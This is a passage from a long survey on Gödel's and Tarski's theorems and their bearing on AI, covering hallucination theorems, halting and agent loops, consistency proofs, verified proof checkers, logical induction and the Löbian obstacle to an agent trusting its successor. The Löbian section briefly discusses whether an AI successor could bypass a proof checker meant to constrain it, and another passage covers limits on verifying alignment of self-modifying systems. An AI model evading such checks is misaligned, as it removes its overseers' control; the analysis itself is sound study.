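| Entry 2 | 7 | 2 | **10** |
| f | 8 | 3 | 11 |

All three entries are right about arithmetic but wrong about f. The theorem guarantees that some computable function disagrees with every model on the list, but that function doesn't have to describe anything people want to know.

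In a variation, every entry makes infinitely many errors. If f(sₙ) differs from the answers of entries 0 to n, then entry 5, for example, is wrong about s₅ and every later question.

The proof works only if a program can list the models. A program can list all models that run within certain time limits, and Xu and colleagues note that current models do. No program can list exactly those programs that always return an answer, so for models in general the paper applies the argument to one model at a time. This shows that every model hallucinates on some computable f, which may differ from model to model. No single f makes every model hallucinate, because some program computes f correctly and that program also counts as a model. The theorem therefore rules out only a universal learner, a single model that could learn every computable f from examples.

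Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is also inevitable in the real world, because their formal world is part of it. This follows only if the facts that people ask about form one of the functions on which the model fails. The paper's better examples are tasks that take too long, such as listing every string of 40 letters that uses only *a* and *b*. There are more than a trillion of these strings, and a model without time to write them all cannot list them correctly, but it could say so instead of inventing an answer.

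Under the paper's definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because it differs from f(s). But in their discussion, Xu and colleagues accept that a model doesn't hallucinate if it never answers. They add that if a model answers even one question outside its training data, some f makes that answer wrong. However, for any answer anyone gives, even a correct one, there is some f that would make it wrong.

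They also say that the theorem does not cover models with outside help, such as search engines and calculators, but that is true only of some kinds of help. A model and a calculator together still form a single program, so the diagonal argument applies to them. The argument does not apply to a model with a database that contains the values of f, because we cannot define f as the opposite of what the model says after looking up f.

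*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that, in practice, models cannot fully correct themselves and will always need external aids. But a model could be wrong about infinitely many questions that nobody will ever ask, such as those longer than a million words. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar argument. As Karpowicz, a Samsung researcher, summarizes it, enough good training data can make hallucinations as rare as we like.

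### A statistical explanation

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Undecidability cannot be the reason, because a birthday is easy to store and compute with. The paper, mostly by researchers at OpenAI, looks for the cause in how developers train and test models.

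In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this can produce errors even if the text contains none. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then they imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The paper proves that

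rate of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes in the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training distribution. The authors argue that δ is usually small after this stage.

If a model has no information about a person's birthday, it might spread its probability evenly over the 365 possible statements, of which one is valid and 364 are false. Each statement gets 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model accepts none of them and gets the valid half of the test wrong. Its rate of mistakes on the test is ½, and δ is 0. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

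When facts follow no pattern, we can use how often each one appears in the training text to estimate how many the model has missed. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of the work, uses an old statistical result. The share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model that has just finished this stage to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

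This explanation takes the division into valid statements and errors as given, so it does not need a definition of truth, and Tarski's theorem has no bearing on it. The theorem also has no bearing on an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework counted anything that could appear in the training documents as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it stated a truth that Wikipedia omits.

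A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. This is consistent with the formula, because such a model imitates its training text badly, which makes δ large. Later stages of training could teach a model to abstain when it is uncertain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. These tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala proposes subtracting points for errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

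OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." This contradicts the title of Xu and colleagues' paper but hardly contradicts their theorem, since they accept that refusing to answer avoids errors. How well abstaining works in practice depends on how well a model can tell when it is uncertain, which only experiments can measure.

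### A trade-off that needs no incompleteness

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a model's internal parts as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and competing to influence the answer. We might want the process that combines their knowledge to report it truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the parts supply, keep every relevant part involved, and give the best answer available. Using a theorem from economics about auctions and similar mechanisms, Karpowicz proves that no process can do all four when the parts compete over a fact they all hold.

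The theorem depends on this picture of the model. Karpowicz says the theorem does not show that any answer is false. An overconfident answer may happen to be right. He mentions Gödel only as a speculative analogy, so the proof does not require the model to be a formal system.

He also describes a 2024 paper in which Banerjee and colleagues argued from Gödel's theorem that a model cannot verify its answers because its training data are incomplete. Here "incomplete" means only that some facts are missing. A telephone directory can be incomplete in this sense, and adding the missing entries can fix it.

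### Fixed networks and open-ended loops

A language model produces each word by passing the text so far through a fixed network. One pass is a large but fixed number of arithmetic operations on numbers of limited precision. The pass always finishes, and we can find out its result by running it. To write a longer text, a program adds the new word to the text and runs the network again.

Li and colleagues argue that because the halting problem is undecidable, a model cannot determine when to stop writing. But developers can set a maximum length. Even without one, a network that reads a limited stretch of text and always picks the most probable next word must eventually stop or repeat itself, like any program with limited memory and no further input. A complete check of the network's behaviour is therefore possible in principle, but there are far too many texts to check in practice. With a vocabulary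 of 100,000 words, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 words.

Models now often work in a loop, running code, saving files and reading them back later. With unlimited storage, such a loop could imitate any Turing machine. No method could then determine, for every loop and every starting task, whether the loop will stop or whether it will ever take a specified action. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly holds that an algorithm can check a general AI system at one fixed moment, but that no algorithm can extend that check to the changes the system makes to itself. It concludes that only narrow AI can be "certified safe forever".

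Undecidability alone does not support such a broad conclusion. It means that no single method can check all such systems, but a particular system may still be easy to check. If a program can modify only the colour of its own display, we can prove that it will never delete a file. The theorems about halting also limit how well anyone can predict what the loop will do, but they don't imply that the model in the loop will say anything false. If the loop receives documents or corrections from people, its program alone no longer determines what it will assert, so we cannot derive a list of theorems from the program.

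### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, apply a diagonal argument to systems that are allowed to abstain. An earlier version of the paper used the words "safe", "trusted" and "general". The current definitions are:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know".
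- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate. They may be mistaken.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem states that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest case, let A be a system that examines programs and reports whether they always stop. Assume that A itself always finishes and gives the same answer each time. We build a program g that consults A about g's own code:

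```
def g():
    if A(g_code) == "always stops":
        while True: pass
    return 0
```

If A answers "always stops", g runs forever and A is wrong. So an accurate A never gives this answer, and g stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that g stops, but A cannot give that answer. A is therefore not a human-level reasoner in the paper's sense.

In this simple case, we can know that g stops without trusting A, because we can run g and see it return 0. Trust matters in the paper's general version, which does not assume that A finishes. There, g takes an input, and the claim is that g stops on every one of infinitely many inputs. Nobody can check that by running g, but a person who trusts A can prove it from the assumption that A is accurate. If that assumption is false, the conclusion may be false too.

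The argument resembles Lucas's, but Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people can do something no machine can. A second machine that assumed A was accurate could also conclude that g stops. If a program could compute a person's answers, we could build a g for that person too. If that person were accurate and trusted, they would fall short of human-level reasoning by the paper's definition. The definition requires success on every problem, including problems built around the system's own answers, which is much more than people usually mean by "human-level".

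Retraining does not remove the limit. A new system A′ may correctly report that the old g stops, but another program can be built around A′ on which A′ fails in the same way. The same argument applies to properties other than stopping, such as whether a program ever enters a state its designers have classed as harmful.

The paper's version with a time limit is harder to dismiss as a fact about infinity. For some number of steps T, such as a billion, a program t runs A to check whether t will stop within T steps. If A answers "no", t stops at once. Otherwise t runs forever. An accurate A cannot quickly answer "no", because t would then stop within T steps. So if A runs for less than about T steps, it must return "don't know". Yet anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that t does not stop within T steps, however large T is.

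Letting A give probabilities does not help either. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system calibrated if the probabilities it states are within 0.25 of the true ones. For every calibrated system that always finishes, they find a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it. The program runs the system repeatedly to find out whether the probability of a particular answer is above a threshold, and acts on the result. The threshold produces a jump like the one that restored the contradiction for Lawvere's theorem.

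Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst cases and that a system might solve a vast number of other problems. They suggest that programs that consult an AI system about themselves may become less far-fetched as people use AI for more purposes. Even then, an accurate system that abstains gives up only the answer to that question.

### Asking chatbots about Gödel

Slebioda (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, asked three questions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, chatbots that newer models have since overtaken. The first was whether Gödel's theorem implies that every self-referential system, including an AI model, must be incomplete. GPT-5 began with a qualified "yes" but concluded that the theorem does not apply to modern AI systems. DeepSeek answered "no", because AI models are not formal systems. Gemini gave a conditional answer, and suggested that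 a more powerful AI system might recognize as true a sentence that a weaker one cannot prove. GPT-5 and DeepSeek were more accurate on this question than the survey by Li and colleagues.

Her second question was whether a machine can present the Gödel sentence for the totality of mathematical truths. All three answered correctly that it cannot. GPT-5 and Gemini explained that this totality is not a formal system of the kind the theorem covers. When she asked whether machines can create their own rules, all three said yes, but only within a framework people have set.

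Slebioda judges that the models reproduced familiar explanations without understanding them, but her questions cannot establish this. Textbooks and articles answer the first two, so a correct reply is weak evidence of understanding and no evidence against it. She also does not compare the models with people or say what answer would have changed her mind.

Slebioda used a better method on another puzzle, the well-known Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining one. Slebioda removed the step in which the host opens a door, so switching no longer helps. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 still answered that the contestant should switch, which suggests that they matched the question to the usual puzzle and repeated its answer.

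A test on Gödel could work the same way, and it would be just as useful for people as for language models. We could ask whether the elementary theory of the real numbers is incomplete, given that it has both addition and multiplication. Someone who remembers only the popular version of the theorem will probably say yes, and someone who checks the conditions will say no.

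## Whether a system can establish its own reliability

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if a formal system F contains PA and is consistent, F does not prove Con(F), a particular sentence expressing F's consistency. People often take this to mean that no system can establish its own reliability, but the theorem is narrower. It leaves open whether F can prove another sentence that expresses its consistency, whether a weaker system can prove its own consistency, and whether a single sentence is the right way to express consistency.

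### Which sentences express consistency

*Intensionality* (2010) credits Feferman with noticing, in 1960, a philosophical difference between Gödel's two theorems. For the first theorem, any formula that is correct for each pair of numbers can serve as Prf(x, y). For the second, the choice of formula matters, because two formulas can agree on every pair of numbers even though PA cannot prove that they always agree.

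The usual example is Rosser's formula, which ignores a proof if the opposite sentence has one with a smaller code. In a consistent system, exactly the same sentences are provable in Rosser's sense as in the ordinary one, as *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) notes. Yet PA can prove that 0 = 0′ has no Rosser proof, as follows:

1. Some number m codes a proof of ¬(0 = 0′), which follows at once from an axiom.
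2. None of the numbers below m codes a proof of 0 = 0′. PA can check this one number at a time.
3. If a number above m codes a proof of 0 = 0′, Rosser's formula does not count it, because m is smaller.

In *My route to arithmetization*, Feferman recalls that his 1960 paper used a non-standard definition of PA's axioms, instead of a non-standard definition of a proof. It accepts an axiom only if no contradiction follows from that axiom and the axioms with smaller codes. If PA is consistent, this definition accepts all of PA's axioms. But PA can prove that the accepted axioms are consistent with one another. This is because any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and the one with the largest code was accepted only because it and the axioms before it are consistent.

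A sentence that expresses a system's consistency should be false if the system is inconsistent. Con(F) meets this condition, but Rosser's and Feferman's sentences do not. Rosser's sentence is true of any inconsistent system in which the first proof of ¬(0 = 0′) comes before the first proof of 0 = 0′. Feferman's is true of every system, because his definition leaves out the axioms that would make the system inconsistent.

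Georg Kreisel proposed a stricter test, by which a formula hardly means "provable" unless the system can prove simple facts about it, such as the derivability conditions. Rosser's formulas fail this test too. According to *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022), some satisfy D2 and others D3, but none can satisfy both, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem would then apply to it. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) rejects Kreisel's argument, which would make it pointless to ask whether a system as weak as Robinson arithmetic, Q, can prove its own consistency.

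### Weak systems that prove their own consistency

Pavel Pudlák showed in 1985 that no consistent formal system containing Q can prove its own consistency. Any consistent system that does prove its own consistency must therefore lack something that Q has.

The most direct approach is to add consistency as an axiom. The diagonal lemma lets us construct the sentence "No proof of 0 = 1 exists from these axioms together with this sentence". If we add this sentence to PA, the new system proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent and the added sentence is false.

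From 1993, the computer scientist Dan Willard looked for systems weak enough to remain consistent when such an axiom is added. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness* (Willard, 2020) describes systems that can express multiplication with a formula meaning "x times y is z", but cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Some cannot even prove that addition, or adding one, always gives a result.

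This helps because proofs about provability need large numbers. To prove D2, for example, a system must show that two proofs can be joined into a longer one, which has a larger code. A system that cannot prove that larger numbers exist may be unable to do this, and Gödel's argument then fails.

How much a system has to give up depends on the kind of proof that its consistency statement covers. Willard considers ordinary proofs and *semantic tableaux*, a method that has no rule for inferring B from A and A → B. Tableaux can prove the same theorems, but their proofs may be much longer. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, gives the boundaries:

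| Operations that the system proves always have a result | Kind of proof | Can such a system prove its own consistency? |
|---|---|---|
| none, not even adding one | ordinary | some can |
| adding one | ordinary | no natural system can |
| addition | tableaux | some can |
| addition and multiplication | tableaux | no natural system can |

A small change can make the second theorem apply again. In the third row, it is enough to let tableaux use every sentence of the form "A or not A" as an axiom. These sentences were already theorems, but having them as axioms shortens proofs.

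Willard's systems are weak in some respects, but for any extension of PA, he constructs one that proves its own consistency and versions of all the extension's theorems of the form "every number passes this test". However, the system's consistency is one of its assumptions, and Willard compares this assumption to an instinctive faith.

*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) gives a more natural example, in which consistency is a theorem and no axiom refers to itself. One axiom states that sets with the same members are identical. Another states that the members of a set that meet a given condition also form a set. A third arranges the sets in levels. Finally, an infinite list of axioms states that the number 0 exists, that 1 exists and so on, with each number treated as a set.

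The theory therefore proves, for each particular number, that it has a successor, but it does not prove that *every* number has one, because a proof can use only finitely many axioms from the list. If the largest number mentioned in those axioms is 1,000, they are all true in a finite world whose numbers stop at 1,000.

The same observation shows why the theory is consistent. Any proof in it uses only finitely many axioms, and some finite world makes all of them true, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction. Pakhomov's main result is that the theory can prove its own consistency. However, the theory is too weak for much of ordinary mathematics. Two numbers may have no sum, and it may be impossible to form the set of all pairs from two given sets.

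### Artemov's proof of PA's consistency

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that we need not weaken PA, because PA can already establish its own consistency. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) starts from Hilbert's request for an operation that transforms any derivation into a form that cannot end in a contradiction, and a proof that the operation always succeeds.

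On this view, consistency is a series of statements, one for each derivation. Let C(n) be ¬Prf(n, ⌜0 = 0′⌝), which means that n does not code a proof of 0 = 0′. The series is C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, whereas Con(PA) is the single sentence ∀x C(x).

If PA is consistent, it proves each member of the series by calculation. Artemov requires more than this, since we should not have to assume that PA is consistent. He requires a *selector proof*, which has two parts:

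- The *selector* is a program that takes any number n and produces a proof in PA of the nth statement.
- The *verifier* is one proof in PA that the selector succeeds for every n.

The computer scientist Moshe Vardi suggested an example to Artemov in 2021. It starts with PA, adds Con(PA), then adds the consistency of the resulting system, and so on through all the finite rounds, as in Lucas's contest. PA^ω is the system with all these axioms. Any derivation in PA^ω uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to the system of some round n. The consistency of that system is an axiom of PA^ω, so the derivation does not end in a contradiction. A program can write out this argument for any derivation, and PA can verify the program. But by the second theorem, PA^ω does not prove Con(PA^ω).

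PA has no such list of consistency axioms, so the selector for PA uses *partial truth predicates*, formulas that define truth for sentences up to a fixed complexity. Given a derivation D, it proceeds as follows:

1. Find a number n such that no formula in D has more than n alternations of "for all" and "there exists".
2. Write down the formula Trₙ, which defines truth for sentences of that complexity.
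3. Prove that every axiom in D satisfies Trₙ and that the rules of inference lead only from formulas that satisfy it to others that do. Every line of D therefore satisfies Trₙ.
4. Prove that 0 = 0′ does not satisfy Trₙ. So 0 = 0′ is not a line of D.

PA can carry out these steps for any D, and can prove that the method always works. It cannot combine the results into a proof of Con(PA), because more complex derivations need more complex truth predicates, and by Tarski's theorem no single formula can replace them all. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls such a selector proof *non-compact*, meaning that no finite part of PA's axioms is enough for all the proofs that the selector produces. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, showed that if one finite part were enough, PA could also prove the universal sentence. Artemov concludes that Gödel's second incompleteness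 theorem rules out only compact proofs of consistency.

Mathematicians already accept selector proofs in other cases, such as complete induction. This is the principle that if a property holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then it holds of every number. PA has no single sentence that expresses this for all properties, but textbooks show how to derive it for any given formula, and mathematicians accept that PA proves complete induction. Artemov argues that anyone who rejects his proof must also deny that PA proves complete induction.

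He also argues that Con(PA) is a stronger statement than PA's consistency. It is false in some non-standard models, but only because of infinite elements that code no real derivation. He concludes that logicians inferred too much from PA's failure to prove Con(PA). Gödel was also cautious, writing in 1931 that his result did not contradict Hilbert's standpoint, since there might be finitary proofs that the system he studied could not express.

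### A selector for an inconsistent system

Selector proofs need the same test as Rosser's and Feferman's sentences: could an inconsistent system have one? It could. For any formal system with enough arithmetic, here is a selector for the statements "n does not code a proof of a contradiction":

```
def selector(n):
    if codes_contradiction(n):
        return n + steps_from_contradiction(n)
    return proof_by_calculation(n)
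```

If n does not code a proof of a contradiction, the program writes out the calculation that shows this. If n does code such a proof, the program adds a few lines to it to derive the statement that n does not, since anything follows from a contradiction. Either way, the result is a correct proof in the system. PA can verify this without determining whether the system is consistent.

In April 2019 the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck raised this problem on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. Heck showed that a fragment of PA proves, for every system T containing Q, that T proves each statement in its own consistency series. This holds even if T is PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. Artemov (2019) replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that Heck's analysis was correct but missed his proposal, which depends on a particular proof. Heck (2019) answered under the same title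 that this proof is just an informal version of the weaker result.

Artemov has since argued that the program above gives a selector proof of the series but does not prove consistency, because it would produce a "fake proof" if it ever encountered a real contradiction. He says a proof of consistency must begin with a *contentual* argument, meaning ordinary mathematical reasoning that explains why a derivation cannot end in a contradiction. Formalizing the argument in PA then shows that it uses no assumptions from outside PA. Unlike the program, the argument about partial truth predicates meets this requirement.

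One might object that this makes the result depend on an informal judgement. Artemov answers that his opponents rely on one too, when they choose Con(PA) over Rosser's sentence. This is a fair reply, but the judgement has to do more work in his case. He extends his method to every formal system in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, and nothing in the construction requires the system to be consistent. Suppose we apply it to PA with 0 = 0′ as an extra axiom, and let D be the one-line derivation of 0 = 0′:

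1. The system proves 0 = 0′, so it proves that 0 = 0′ satisfies the truth predicate.
2. It also proves that 0 = 0′ does not satisfy the truth predicate.
3. From the second fact, it concludes that 0 = 0′ is not a line of D, which is false.

So the selector based on truth predicates also works for an inconsistent system. The reasoning goes wrong by starting from a false axiom, and we can see this only by judging whether the axiom is true. PA*, which is PA plus ¬Con(PA), has a selector proof of its own consistency, even though it proves the standard sentence expressing its own inconsistency.

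Artemov partly accepts this. He writes that the value of such a proof depends on how far we already trust the system. Someone who trusts PA can use his argument to see that ruling out a contradiction in any given derivation requires no principle from outside PA, but a reader who doubts PA has no reason to believe the proofs the selector produces.

Gadsby shows that a system T has a selector proof of the consistency of a system W if and only if T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When T and W are the same system, this statement is just "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". When they differ, it can be informative, and logicians have used selector proofs to compare systems in this way. Gadsby's result also explains why, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found in 2019, PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). If it had one, PA + Con(PA) would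 prove its own consistency, and so would be inconsistent.

### Does Con(PA) claim too much?

The argument that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency has a separate weakness. In *Forward*, another post to the mailing list, Heck (2019) objects that non-standard models help to explain why PA does not prove Con(PA) but do not affect what Con(PA) means. We read "for all x" in arithmetic as "for all ordinary numbers", so Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent.

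Heck compares PA's consistency statement with the Paris–Harrington theorem, a statement about finite sets that is true but unprovable in PA. That theorem is also false in some non-standard models, yet nobody concludes that it is really about infinite elements. Goodstein's theorem is another such case, and Gadsby includes both among the statements that have selector proofs in PA. For any starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and PA can prove that it always has such a proof. If a selector proof is enough, then PA proves Goodstein's theorem too, although Kirby and Paris showed that it does not. Artemov could accept this and say that PA proves the theorem as a series. But he would then be using "prove" in a new sense, and the earlier results would still be correct in the old sense.

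Other logicians disagree about how much Artemov has shown. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, considered the result philosophically unoriginal, because logicians had long known that PA proves the consistency of arbitrarily large parts of itself. Chow also worried about counting a series as finitarily provable whenever each of its members is. Any proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would then make the conjecture finitarily provable, even if the proof itself were not finitary. Artemov (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, denied holding this general principle. His later definition meets the objection because it also requires PA to prove that the selector works.

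Cheng's *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) is more favourable. Cheng thinks Artemov vindicates Hilbert's programme to some extent. Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) extends the proof to set theory and takes a middle position. On this view, a single procedure can rule out a contradiction in each derivation, which is more than a list of separate calculations but less than a proof of Con(PA).

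Getting from the procedure to Con(PA) means inferring "C(n) is true, for every n" from "PA proves C(n), for every n". This inference assumes that any statement of this form that PA proves is true. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove this assumption, because it would then prove Con(PA). Hilbert wanted a consistency proof that would persuade critics of infinite methods, and those critics disputed this assumption.

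Artemov also argues in his survey against Lucas and Penrose, on the grounds that a machine that can verify its own consistency lacks the limitation that was supposed to distinguish it from a human mind. But Lucas's challenge to the machine was about Gödel sentences, and Artemov agrees that a consistent machine of this kind cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Lucas could still write that sentence down and claim to know that it is true. The selector proof refutes only the looser claim that a machine cannot reason in general terms about its own proofs. Putnam's objection that Lucas would first have to know that the machine is consistent is stronger, and it does not depend on how we express consistency.

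### Proof checkers verified in their own language

Artemov also expects his result to remove an obstacle to theorem provers that verify themselves. Programmers have already verified parts of several proof checkers using the checkers' own languages. A checker is reliable if its logic is consistent and its program accepts only proofs that follow the rules of that logic. The second incompleteness theorem restricts proofs of consistency, but it does not prevent a proof that the program follows the rules, which would rule out programming errors.

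In 2006 John Harrison used his proof checker, HOL Light, to verify a detailed model of most of its own core, the roughly 400 lines of code it depends on. He could not expect HOL Light to prove its full logic consistent, so he proved two related results instead. HOL Light can prove the consistency of a weaker version of its logic, which lacks the axiom that an infinite collection exists. With an added axiom that supplies a much larger infinite collection, it can prove the consistency of the full logic. Neither result would satisfy someone who doubts the logic, but a mistake in the rules would probably have made both proofs fail.

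MetaRocq, a project by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, includes a checker for the core logic of the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. They proved in Rocq that the checker accepts only what the rules allow. Their proof assumes that every calculation in this logic eventually finishes. That assumption implies the logic is consistent, so one would not expect to be able to prove it in Rocq.

In 2024, Mario Carneiro presented Lean4Lean, a checker for Lean written in Lean. It could check Lean's whole mathematical library, but took 20 to 50 per cent longer than the standard checker. Carneiro also began proving in Lean that the program follows Lean's rules. Proving that the rules themselves are consistent requires stronger assumptions, such as axioms of set theory that assert the existence of extremely large infinite sets.

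These projects replace trust in thousands of lines of code with trust in a short list of mathematical assumptions. This is a large gain because programmers make mistakes far more often than logicians find contradictions in well-studied systems. People still have to trust the computer that runs the checker.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that relies on proofs may also need to decide whether to trust another reasoner, such as an improved version of itself. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute showed that Löb's theorem makes this difficult, a problem they called the *Löbian obstacle*.

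Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a system T, that the action will achieve its goal. It is considering whether to build a successor that reasons faster but uses the same system and rule. Let B mean "the successor takes a certain action", and let G mean "the goal is achieved". As before, □ means "T proves that".

1. The agent knows the successor's rule, so it can prove B → □(B → G). In words, the successor will take the action only if it has a proof that the action achieves the goal.
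2. Before approving the successor, the agent wants to prove B → G.
3. It could do so if it could prove □(B → G) → (B → G), which means that if T proves that the action achieves the goal, then it does.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves B → G.

So the agent cannot use its knowledge of the successor's rule to approve the action. It has to find its own proof that the action is safe. This defeats the purpose of building a faster successor, which is supposed to handle situations that the agent has not thought through.

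The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker system. If the agent's system is T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can trust only a still weaker one. An agent that starts with ten such principles, each covering the system below it, can approve a chain of ten successors, the last of which has none of these principles.

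Artemov's approach does not remove the obstacle. Gadsby notes that for each proof and each sentence A, PA proves "if this is a proof of A, then A". The agent can therefore accept any proof that the successor shows it. But to approve the successor in advance, the agent needs a general statement that also covers proofs not yet found, and PA's separate statements do not imply one. Engineers could require the successor to submit each proof to a checker before acting. The agent then would not need to trust the successor's proofs in general, as long as the checker stays in place and the successor can't bypass it.

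An agent that gets around this obstacle by assuming its own system is reliable can fail to achieve its goal, as the *procrastination paradox* shows. In the paradox, an agent's goal is for someone to press a button, today or on any later day. Each day, the agent can press the button or leave it to its successor, which follows the same rule. It reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. If such proofs are reliable, someone will press it in either case, so today's agent can leave it. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

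Löb's theorem can also help agents to cooperate. Suppose two copies of a program each have to choose whether to cooperate, and each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. If A means "both copies cooperate", then □A → A is provable from their code, so by Löb's theorem A is provable too. Copies that search long enough will find the proof and cooperate. A is a practical example of Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability. This result does not solve the problem of the successor, because it works only when a proof of A is enough to make A true, which is not the case for a claim such as "the bridge will hold".

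### Logical induction

Another approach uses probabilities instead of requiring proof. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* lists *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, as a partial answer to the Löbian obstacle. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it finds more proofs. For example, it may assign 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is 7 until it calculates the digit.

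Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices in a betting market. A ticket for a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, so a 10% probability means a price of ten cents. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. If the prices followed an error pattern that a fast program could detect, a trader could exploit it, so the pattern cannot last.

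A form of self-trust follows from this one requirement. Roughly, the reasoner's current probability for a sentence, given that it will later assign that sentence a probability above 90%, is at least about 90%. This resembles the reflection principle □A → A, with "I will be confident of A" in place of "A is provable". It does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the reasoner never becomes certain that its later beliefs are correct. The trust is approximate and guaranteed only in the long run.

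The approximation also lets the reasoner handle sentences about its own probabilities. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below 50% today. Any definite answer would be wrong, but if the reasoner considers one such sentence each day, the probabilities it assigns approach 50%. The self-trust result avoids sharp thresholds for the same reason, treating "above 90%" as a matter of degree near the boundary. This is similar to the smooth rules in the discussion of Lawvere's theorem, which left some probability unchanged.

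A logical inductor based on PA assigns probabilities to statements about PA's consistency. Suppose a program computes a limit on proof length for each day. However fast the limits grow, the probability the inductor assigns each day to PA having no proof of a contradiction within that day's limit approaches 100%. But the probability it assigns to Con(PA), the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction of any length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 100%, because PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA).

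The known method for computing these probabilities is far too slow to use, and the guarantees do not specify how long the reasoner takes to become reliable. The guarantees also cover only beliefs, so an agent that trusted its successor's beliefs would still need another reason to think the successor would pursue the same goal.

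## Whether a system can express truth for its own language

By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic. This restricts a reasoner less than one might expect, because we rarely need the word "true" to assert one particular sentence. We can say "7 is prime" instead of "'7 is prime' is true". We need the word to endorse many sentences at once, or sentences we can't repeat, as in "Every theorem of PA is true" or "What she told you yesterday is true". PA can prove each of its theorems, but it can't express the claim that they are all true. Logicians have found several ways to recover some of this ability, but each has drawbacks.

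### Tarski's ladder of languages

Tarski's solution was to express truth for one language in another. Let L₀ be the language of PA. L₁ adds a predicate "true₀", which applies only to sentences of L₀ and obeys rules such as "'A and B' is true₀ if and only if A is true₀ and B is true₀". L₂ adds "true₁" for the sentences of L₁, and so on.

The liar sentence causes no contradiction here. "This sentence is not true₀" belongs to L₁, so "true₀" does not apply to it. That is what the sentence says, so it is true₁. Each new predicate also lets a reasoner prove more, and the first is enough to prove that PA is consistent.

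The drawback is that "true" splits into infinitely many words, and speakers have to know which one they need. Suppose Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is untrue, and Dean says the same about Nixon. Each would need a "true" from a higher level than the other's, which is impossible. Yet we may have no trouble judging what they said. If Nixon once said something true about Watergate, then Dean's remark is false. This example comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke (1975), who also pointed out that ordinary facts can make a sentence refer to itself, and that we may need empirical evidence to discover this. For example, "The sentence on the board in room 12 is not true" is an ordinary remark unless someone has written it on that board. No rule of grammar can therefore exclude all such sentences.

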